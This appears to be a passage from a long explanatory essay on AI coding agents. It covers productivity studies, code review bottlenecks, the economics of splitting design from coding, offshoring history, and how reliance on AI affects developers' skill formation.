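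The percentages are a poor guide to what a professional team would gain, because they count each developer equally. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase, and the typical Claude Code adopter made only about three commits a week before adopting it. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 62% figure is probably closer to what full-time engineers experience.

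The results for releases are also less certain than the rest because they cover only the small minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and for Codex were close to zero. However, Demirer and colleagues report that the gains shrink in the same way among developers at every level of activity.

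They also examined app stores, which show whether anyone uses the new software. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's store fell each year, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that increase began before agents were available. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

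In the three stores that record use, new apps received no more ratings or downloads in total in their first three months than before. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more time for apps than before.

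They do argue that the growing share of unused apps rules out another possibility, that people are switching to new apps that suit them better. But the share alone can't rule this out, because the number of apps that get used can rise even as the unused share grows. If 40,000 new apps a month become 70,000, and the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises from 8,400 to 9,800.

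### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review and design decisions. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At a very high elasticity, either input can almost replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which is close to the shoe example.

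For a simple example, let *A* be the amount of work AI does and *H* the amount of human effort, and give them equal weight. Output *Y* is then

*Y* = (0.5 × *A*^(−3) + 0.5 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*.

| AI's work (*A*) | Human effort (*H*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
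| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Doubling AI's work raises output by about 21%. As *A* grows further, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so increasing AI's work alone cannot raise output by more than about 26%. Once AI's work has doubled, 10% more human effort raises output more than any further increase in AI's work.

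The real estimate gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 rather than 0.5, and applies the formula five times between lines of code and releases. With those numbers, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% if nothing else changed. Yet supervised agents raised releases by 20% in the same study. They could exceed this limit because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

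The elasticity is not a permanent limit on what AI can do for software. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the autocomplete results alone, and they call their model highly stylised. The model also holds human effort constant at every stage, but a team that spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

### Completed work at 718 companies

Most of the software that companies write for their own use or for other businesses doesn't appear in app stores or public projects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this kind of work at 718 firms. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events, including code changes, task records and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026.

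The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal approval, security checks and trial runs take longer at some companies than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or never. The comparison is valid if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
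|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

"Assistants" here means tools that suggest code as people type or chat. The last row counts items in Jira, a program for tracking work. An item is resolved once its code is running in the live product. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work.

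Chen and Stratton checked whether bigger tasks were hiding a real gain. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average prediction did not change.

Chen and Stratton found much smaller increases in code than Demirer and colleagues did. One reason is that Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had adopted AI, including people who hardly used it.

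Firms might also have used the time they saved to manage with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. If 13.8% fewer engineers did 12% more work, work per engineer would have risen by 30%. Both extremes are unlikely to be true at once, but the data are compatible with a moderate gain per engineer.

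### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more changes to read, and a larger share of those changes needed revision. Reviewers also wrote more comments, and reviews took longer.

A modest increase in pull requests can cause long delays. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 25 a week and receive 20. In a simple model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time in review is 1/(25 − 20) of a week, or one working day. If the team submits 20% more, or 24 a week, the average becomes 1/(25 − 24), or a full week, which is five times as long. Above 25 a week, the backlog grows until the reviewers read faster, skip some changes or persuade their colleagues to submit less.

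*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), an article on how agents are changing collaboration, cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Across 22,000 developers, the median time in review was 441.5% higher in the period of highest use, and 31.3% more pull requests went through without review. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and Faros has an interest in companies worrying about such delays.

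Developers describe the same problem in Newman and colleagues' survey, where 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI and 22% said it had become easier. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of the respondents, 60% saw overly large changes more often than before, and 13% saw them less often.

Review does not fully explain why the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing it. In Demirer and colleagues' figures for supervised agents, the gain falls from 741% in lines of code to 109% in commits before a developer asks anyone for a review. Wordy code and code that the developer throws away probably account for part of that drop. Review could explain only the later fall from 65% in pull requests to 20% in releases, but testing, product decisions and the release schedule could also contribute to it.

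Chen and Stratton's result for completed work is also possible without a bottleneck. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the speedup formula from the first section predicts a gain of about 7%, which their estimates do not rule out. The changes in reviews are better evidence for a bottleneck.

### What the measures miss

Counts of finished work can also miss changes in how a team works. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will make 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many features. A company may also decide how many tasks to start based on its budget or customer requests, in which case faster engineers would not complete more of them. They might instead write better documentation, add tests or go home earlier, none of which the count would include. Developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their work, including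 how many tests they wrote, sometimes depended on whether they could use AI.

Higher-quality software would be an important gain, but neither large study measures quality well. Demirer and colleagues can only infer it from ratings and downloads. This gap could also make AI look better than it is, because a resolved task counts the same whether its code is sound or will need repair later.

Pull request records are becoming less complete. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with agents, without opening a pull request. Review done there does not appear in the data most researchers use. Pull request counts are also less informative when agents open more than 17 million a month on GitHub, as they did in June 2026.

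Both studies are also limited by the age of the tools they cover. Demirer and colleagues' adopters started using agents during 2025, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. Neither study covers Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Maintainers would accept code from these models more often than code from their predecessors, so it should need fewer rounds of correction. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect on commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues think better models, rather than practice, caused the rise. If so, the figures for late 2026 are probably higher, at least for the amount of code.

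### Whether AI review could remove the bottleneck

If reviewers are the constraint, the obvious remedy is to have AI review code too, and one medium-sized business software company tried this on a large scale. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company, from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper is by some of the researchers who had studied Cursor's effect on open-source projects.

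The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to developers' use of AI. The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. The monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

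Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company coped mostly by relying on AI review:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

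The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Careful human review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and automatic review and silent approval handled the rest of the increase in pull requests.

By one standard this worked, since the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and fixes after merging did not become more common. AI review may have caught what people used to catch, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works but will be hard to change. He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra pull requests achieved, so the case shows that a company can get more changes through review, but not that its customers got twice as much useful software.

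The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, since it had no limits on AI spending and a good deal of new code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A bank with 20-year-old software is therefore unlikely to see the same gain.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews involving agents were faster in some groups of projects, but that reviews involving AI were slower in projects that had adopted language models rapidly. On public GitHub, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that fewer of them are reviewed, so some of the speed may come from skipping review.

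Results may differ so much because a small difference in how useful an AI reviewer's comments are can decide whether a review bottleneck disappears or gets worse. If a team opens 24 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 25, queueing arithmetic gives an average of five working days in review. An AI reviewer that saves people 10% of their time per change raises their capacity to about 28 and cuts that average to 1.3 days. If checking the AI's comments instead adds 5% to the time people spend on each change, their capacity falls just below 24 and the backlog never clears.

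AI review also does not address one cause of the extra work, which is that some authors cannot explain the changes they submit. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. When an author has not read the agent's code, the reviewer is the first person who has to understand it. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before submitting, which moves some of the work back to the person who asked for the code.

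## What it costs to split one job into two

Delegating code to an agent splits a job that one person used to do and gives reviewers extra work. The other drawbacks are easier to understand if we know why the same people have usually both designed and coded software.

### Why the same people design and code

Many companies already divide some software work into separate roles. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) gives V-Modell XT and Scrum as examples. V-Modell XT is a process that defines dozens of roles, and Scrum is a way of running small teams in which one person, the product owner, decides the requirements. Even so, the developers who write the code usually settle whatever the requirements leave open, and they design at least part of what they build.

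The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave a general explanation in 1992. People who specialise get better at a narrow task, but somebody then has to fit the specialists' work together. If *n* people divide a job, output per person is

*y*(*n*) = *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*)

Here *B* is what each person produces at that level of specialisation, and *C* is the cost of coordination. Both rise with *n*, so dividing the job further is worthwhile only while *B* rises faster than *C*.

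Suppose one person working alone produces 10 units. Two specialists produce 13 each but lose 2 each to coordination, which leaves 11 each. Three specialists produce 15 each but lose 5 each, which leaves 10 each, so the job is best divided between two people. If a new tool halves the coordination losses, two specialists produce 12 each and three produce 12.5 each, so the job is best divided among three.

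Becker and Murphy pointed out that no historian specialises in just a few years of history. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports an exaggerated version by the economist Luis Garicano, in which an expert on 13 May 1775 would lose more by coordinating with the experts on 12 and 14 May than they could gain from such narrow knowledge.

In *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) lists three coordination costs from Becker and Murphy's paper. Specialists have weaker incentives to care about the final result, people who depend on each other can hold up each other's work to get better terms, and misunderstandings increase as the number of specialists grows.

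Liu also found signs that software teams can easily specialise too much. Liu measured how far members of 64,400 GitHub teams kept to separate kinds of work, such as the user interface or the server, from 2017 to 2023. Some teams began using a GitHub feature that spreads tasks evenly among members. Compared with similar teams that did not use it, they became less specialised, wrote 21% more code, communicated 13% more and scored 4% higher on a measure of users' appreciation. In general, specialised teams had slightly more of their code accepted but took about a day longer to resolve users' problems.

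The draft is preliminary, and lines of code are a poor measure of output. Splitting interface work from server work is also different from splitting design from coding. But the result makes sense if working on one part of a program teaches people something useful about the rest.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply this reasoning to jobs that AI can partly do. They model a job with two tasks, which for a developer could be design and coding. Employers pay for the whole job rather than for each task. When AI becomes good at coding, a developer can use it as an assistant and still do both tasks, or AI can write the code by itself while a person does only the design.

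Taking coding out of the job can save more of the developer's time, but separating coding from design has a cost. If this cost is low, the job is a weak bundle, and AI makes it narrower. In a strong bundle, where the cost is high, the developer keeps both tasks and AI improves their work.

According to CIO's *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (2026), separating tasks is expensive when they need a shared context, when doing one makes a person better at the other, or when one person must be liable for all of them. Software work meets each condition to some extent. In the online shop, the person who sets the cancellation deadline and the person who writes the code both need to know that orders go to the warehouse once an hour. Hashimoto improved his design because he had seen how badly the code fitted together. If the refund is wrong, somebody has to answer for it, whether the mistake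 was in the rule or in the arithmetic.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano adds that a job is hard to split when nobody can predict which tasks a piece of work will involve. A Chinese customer service company could have given routine enquiries to AI and delicate ones to people, but routine enquiries often turn delicate, and a manager there said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. Software has the same problem, as Mastykarz's example of the new button shows.

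The predictions about employment depend on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI takes over half the human work in each program and the price falls by half. If customers then buy 2.8 times as much software, total human work rises by about 40%. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by 30%. Human work declines when halving the price less than doubles sales. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains that the model predicts a decline in weakly bundled jobs only when demand responds this little, while strongly bundled jobs don't decline until AI gets extremely good.

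Pay depends on which part of the job remains. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) reports Garicano's view that the real threat to workers is unbundling, or splitting a job into parts, rather than automation. If AI takes over the part that needed expertise, more people can do what is left, and their competition drives down its pay. Losing the easy part can have the opposite effect. Employment at American travel agencies is more than 60% below its dot-com peak because customers can now book flights online, but average weekly pay there rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may only reflect lower-paid agents leaving.

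In a strong bundle, workers keep a larger share of the revenue because the employer still needs them for the whole service. By this reasoning, developers who only design would earn more if design was already the scarce skill, and less if their pay mostly reflected their ability to code.

We can't tell from the theory which kind of bundle a developer's job is. Coy's account of Garicano's talk lists writing a function in a well-specified program among the tasks AI can already do alone. That seems right, but somebody has to specify the program well, and that work is part of the cost of splitting the job. Garicano said there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

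### How AI could make jobs broader

In Garicano and colleagues' model, AI either narrows a job or leaves its boundaries alone. Two other models allow it to make jobs broader.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with the person checking only the last result. For example, AI might fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report. Adding a step to such a chain requires no extra check, but it lowers the chance that the final result is right.

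As a result, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose that it takes an hour to check AI's work and that AI tries again after each failure:

- AI codes a feature correctly 80% of the time, so coding costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 hours of checking on average.
- A person can plan the feature in 0.9 hours. AI gets the plan right 90% of the time, so using AI for the plan alone would cost 1/0.9 = 1.11 hours, and the person should do it.
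- If the person plans and AI codes, the total is 0.9 + 1.25 = 2.15 hours.
- If AI does both and the person checks only the code, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the cost is 1/0.72 = 1.39 hours.

Having AI do both steps in a chain is cheaper as long as it gets the plan right at least 59% of the time. Below that level, improvements in AI's planning save nothing because a person still does the planning. Above it, the employer hands over both steps at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues use such thresholds to explain why a new technology can improve for years with little effect on productivity and then cause a sudden reorganisation.

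In the model, checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, which is doubtful for software. An agent that planned the cancellation feature has also decided what happens to orders already at the warehouse, and a reviewer has to find that decision in the code. If checking the combined result takes 1.6 hours instead of one, the chain takes 2.22 hours, and the person should do the planning after all.

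In data on AI use across many occupations, AI tends to perform steps that are next to each other in a workflow. It is also more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it already performs the steps around them. This fits the model, although neighbouring steps may also be alike in ways the data do not capture.

Over a longer period, employers can redraw jobs. A broad job needs someone with more skills, who must be paid more, while narrow jobs need more handoffs. AI can take over skilled steps, so that one person can manage a broader job, but it can also make handoffs easier, which favors narrow jobs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

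Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, starts from the expertise each task requires. A job's most expert task determines its pay, so having an expert do easy tasks as well is wasteful. But anyone who takes over the easy tasks has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface, and can widen the job when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context. AI can also change job boundaries without automating any task, by making it easier to take over work that somebody else began.

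Coding agents fit both descriptions. Anyone can type a request, as OpenAI's product managers and designers already do, but Hashimoto got good results largely because he knew his own program. A company could therefore give simple changes to people who have never programmed and also give its developers broader jobs. Gans argues that researchers have to measure how jobs have changed, because they can't infer this from the share of tasks that AI can do. He also shows that a strong bundle can protect an expert's job while a less expert colleague who used to do the automated task loses theirs.

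### A delegation that saves two hours

A developer can compare the costs and savings for a single task in the same way. Suppose that a feature takes 16 hours to code by hand and that an agent saves all of them. In return, the developer spends 6 extra hours writing a specification, 5 checking the code and 3 on rework. The net saving is 16 − (6 + 5 + 3) = 2 hours. In general, delegation saves time if

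coding time saved > extra specification + extra checking + expected rework

A saving this small is easy to lose:

| Change to the example | Net saving |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| Unfamiliar code takes 8 hours to check | −1 hour |
| Rework takes twice as long | −1 hour |
| The developer knows the code well and could write the feature in 12 hours | −2 hours |
| Good automatic tests reduce checking to 3 hours | 4 hours |
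| The developer adapts an old specification in 2 hours | 6 hours |

The 3 hours of rework are an average, which could reflect a 25% chance of a misunderstanding that takes 12 hours to repair. If that chance is above about 42%, delegation takes more time than it saves. Most tasks would still go well at that rate, so a developer could easily remember the successes and underestimate the average rework.

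The saved and added hours may also belong to different people. If a junior developer would have written the code but a senior one writes the specification and checks the work, delegation loses money once the senior developer's time costs about 14% more than the junior's, even before counting the agent's charges.

Delegation should also be compared with using AI as an assistant. Suppose the developer keeps the whole task, and AI assistance saves 7 hours of coding but adds 2 of checking, for a net saving of 5 hours. Delegation would then be a mistake, even though it saves 2 hours over coding by hand. Garicano and colleagues model this choice between assisting a worker and taking a task away. A team with a deadline might still delegate if the agent can finish sooner.

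Developers seem to make similar calculations. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about when they chose to work without one. Of these, 59% did so when it was faster or easier to do the task themselves, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Their estimates may be wrong, as developers' estimates were in METR's first trial. In addition, 51% worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and counting the hours spent on one task misses these benefits.

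### Coders and offshore teams

Employers tried to separate coding from design long before AI. In the late 1940s, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann described how to prepare problems for an electronic computer. They saw planning, which produced a flow diagram, as the hard part, and expected turning each box of the diagram into machine instructions to be fairly routine. Early computing projects often gave this "coding" to women with low status and pay. The historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), argues that the distinction soon blurred because coding proved much harder than managers had expected, and "programmers" came to do both.

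Assemblers and compilers later automated the part that really was routine, the translation of exact instructions into machine code. This task was weakly bundled with the rest of the job and had a standard interface, so machines took it over, as the models would predict. Much of what programmers now call coding is the work that remained. This history suggests that managers can badly misjudge which part of the work is routine, but it does not show that the remaining part must stay with people.

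Offshoring was another attempt, in which many Western companies from the 1990s sent specifications to contractors in countries with lower wages, especially India. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs*, examined six such projects at a large German financial company. The client had extra costs for writing specifications and designs, passing on knowledge, and controlling and coordinating the work. These costs were much higher when a project required knowledge of the client's business and systems. Contractors who had worked for the client before needed less help, but in the most specialised projects their experience did not fully offset the higher costs.

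In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) used records of code changes and a survey of developers. Changes that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at a single site, probably because they also involved more people, and changes with more people take longer. The same pattern appeared in a second organisation.

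The study measured calendar time rather than hours of work, and the sites did not simply divide design from coding, so the figure of two and a half cannot be used directly in the break-even formula. It is better evidence of how long work can wait when it involves several people in different places.

Offshoring nevertheless became a large industry, because large enough savings on wages can cover the cost of a lot of coordination. Agents may also save enough to cover it, since writing code with them costs very little.

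### How an agent differs from a remote contractor

An agent should avoid most of the delay that Herbsleb and Mockus measured, because it responds within minutes and adds no one to the discussion. A developer can discard its work and start again without offending anyone or renegotiating a contract. An agent also will not demand more money halfway through a project, so two of the costs on Liu's list, weak incentives and people holding up each other's work, largely disappear.

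Misunderstandings remain, and they may have always been the larger problem. Dibbern and colleagues found that most of the extra costs in their six projects came from dealing with differences in what the client and the contractors knew, rather than from contractors taking advantage of the client.

In the 16-hour example, all 14 added hours are a person's time, and faster replies from the agent would reduce them only slightly. Coy writes that coordinating with an AI collaborator is nearly free, which is true of sending it a message but not of this added time.

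In some ways, an agent is harder to work with than a good contractor. A contractor who works for the same client for years learns how its business works, and can call the warehouse when a specification makes no sense. With an agent, a team has to write down whatever it wants to carry over to the next task. This takes time, but the team can reuse the notes on every later task, so a team that delegates often can spread that time over many tasks.

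Liability also differs between contractors and AI agents. A client can sue a contractor or stop hiring it, and the contractor has a reputation to protect, but Garicano points out that nobody can sue an AI agent. A developer who delegates the coding to one therefore still has to answer for the whole result, which is one of the conditions that make a bundle strong.

### What developers keep and what they hand over

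Ververs and colleagues began with the writings of four early users of coding agents in 2025, including Hashimoto and Willison. These programmers delegated much of the coding but kept the decisions about what to build, how to organise it and whether it was good enough. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked a larger group who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the answers from the 171 respondents who used agents:

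| Task | Mainly or only a person | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding when and why to reorganise code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that code works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing ideas for a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
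| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing, and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Carrying out mechanical clean-up | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

This is close to the proposal, except that review is divided almost evenly. The respondents also gave agents more to do than the four early users had. Splitting up work and judging which information a task needs had been human jobs in 2025, but the respondents considered them shared. Almost all of them agreed that developers must take responsibility for an agent's mistakes.

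Ververs and colleagues also described two ways of working: the developer can hand over a task and judge the result, or work through it with the agent. Working through it together takes continuous attention but leaves the developer with a better understanding. Among agent users, 34% preferred to work this way on a familiar change that was easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar part of the system where mistakes would be hard to see. How closely design and coding are linked therefore seems to vary by task, even for the same developer.

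Some respondents' choices had little to do with efficiency. One saw software as a craft and asked what their own value would be if they only defined tasks. Another had been coding for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities. High independence was most common in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common in planning (34%) and security (39%). But the activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% could reflect individual developers' habits with particular activities, or measurement error.

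These results may seem to conflict with the large differences in Ververs and colleagues' table, possibly because Wu and colleagues asked about broad activities, each of which contains both decisions and routine work. In testing, for example, most of Ververs and colleagues' respondents kept the job of deciding what would count as evidence, and most handed over writing and running the tests. If so, a company would have to divide the work within each activity and could not simply assign planning to people and testing to agents.

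Developers stayed involved in the work they delegated to agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Of all respondents, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but also found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The hardest was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

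Neither sample represents developers in general. Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Wu and colleagues used social media and Prolific, a site for paid surveys, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other poor responses. Ververs and colleagues also asked who *should* do each task, which may differ from who does it in practice.

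Companies may need to redesign jobs to benefit much from agents. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 25% of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% that it had fallen. Those with the largest gains most often credited redesigned workflows, which usually meant new roles for developers. However, McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and successful companies may have reorganised more because they had more money and better managers.

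### Broader freelance projects

Freelance work could show changes in job boundaries early, because a client can choose a new combination of tasks for every project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, analysed what clients requested up to the end of 2025. Posts in which clients asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted AI's output improved averaged 3.35 tasks, compared with 3.19 in other posts.

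AI-related posts differed from the others more in which tasks they combined than in how many they included. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in the others. One typical AI-related project combined building a chatbot with connecting AI to an existing application.

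If clients were using AI to break projects into smaller pieces, we would expect the opposite. But the comparison is between two kinds of project, not the same kind before and after AI. Many of the uncommon pairs combine an AI task with an older one, so they partly reflect new products. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has caused traditional tasks to recombine more generally.

AI-related projects were also bigger than similar kinds of projects posted in the same month. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The hourly rates clients offered were only about 1.5% higher, so clients were mostly buying more work rather than paying much more for the skill of combining tasks.

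Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of all Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points, while mobile development's share rose by 2.3 and software testing's by 0.6. Some clients may now build websites with AI and pay people to test them, but we can't tell from these shares whether the same clients were behind both changes.

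## Whether people can keep design skill without writing code

Most developers who use agents want to keep deciding how a program is organised and hand over much of the coding. This could work well for people who already know how to design, but fail in the long run if designers learn what works by coding. Hashimoto, for example, learned to recognise a bad data structure by writing programs himself.

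*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers used to learn while fixing bugs. They would search for answers, compare possible fixes, and write one they could justify, picking up facts about libraries, structures and trade-offs that they had not set out to learn. A developer who pastes the error message into an agent gets a working fix in seconds and may learn nothing from it. Naur's view that programming mainly produces knowledge in programmers' heads raises the same worry.

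Coding surely teaches people something about design. The division of labour is in trouble only if they can't learn it some other way.

### Bainbridge's operators

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where an automatic system did the routine work and a human operator watched it and took over when something went wrong. Designers of these systems often thought operators were unreliable, yet left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

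Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines the operator. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. People learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, and they forget what they rarely use. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what it was doing, but someone called in during an emergency has no time for that.

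She also reported a concern that the supervisors of her day, who had once run the plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Software differs from a chemical plant in ways that help the developer. A plant operator may have minutes to react, while a developer can usually spend an afternoon studying the code. Agents also still make enough mistakes to give their supervisors regular practice, and Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep their experience. Her point about knowledge applies more directly, since a developer who approves a structure but never has to work with it gets little feedback on whether it was a good choice. But her argument is based on studies of process control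 and doesn't establish how much practice a software designer needs.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A person can fail to learn a new skill, lose an old one, or not know a particular program. Someone who relied on AI for their first project with a library may never have learned it. Someone who coded for ten years and then delegated for five may be out of practice. Even an excellent developer has trouble at first understanding code that somebody else wrote.

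These problems need different remedies. A few hours or days of reading may be enough for a developer who doesn't know the code, while a person who never learned to design has to start from the beginning. The literature often confuses them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, discusses an experiment by Shen and Tamkin under the heading of skill atrophy, and Mehra and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that skills are eroding. But the participants were learning a library none of them had used before, so they had no skill with it to lose.

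### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks: writing a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution on request.

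Afterwards they all took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, since an AI tool or a web search can easily correct mistakes in syntax.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people, all in the group without AI, ran out of time on the second task.

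Shen and Tamkin think people learned by running into errors. The median developer without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested. Retyping the assistant's code by hand took longer than pasting it and did not noticeably improve quiz scores.

Scores within the AI group varied enormously with how people used the assistant:

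| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
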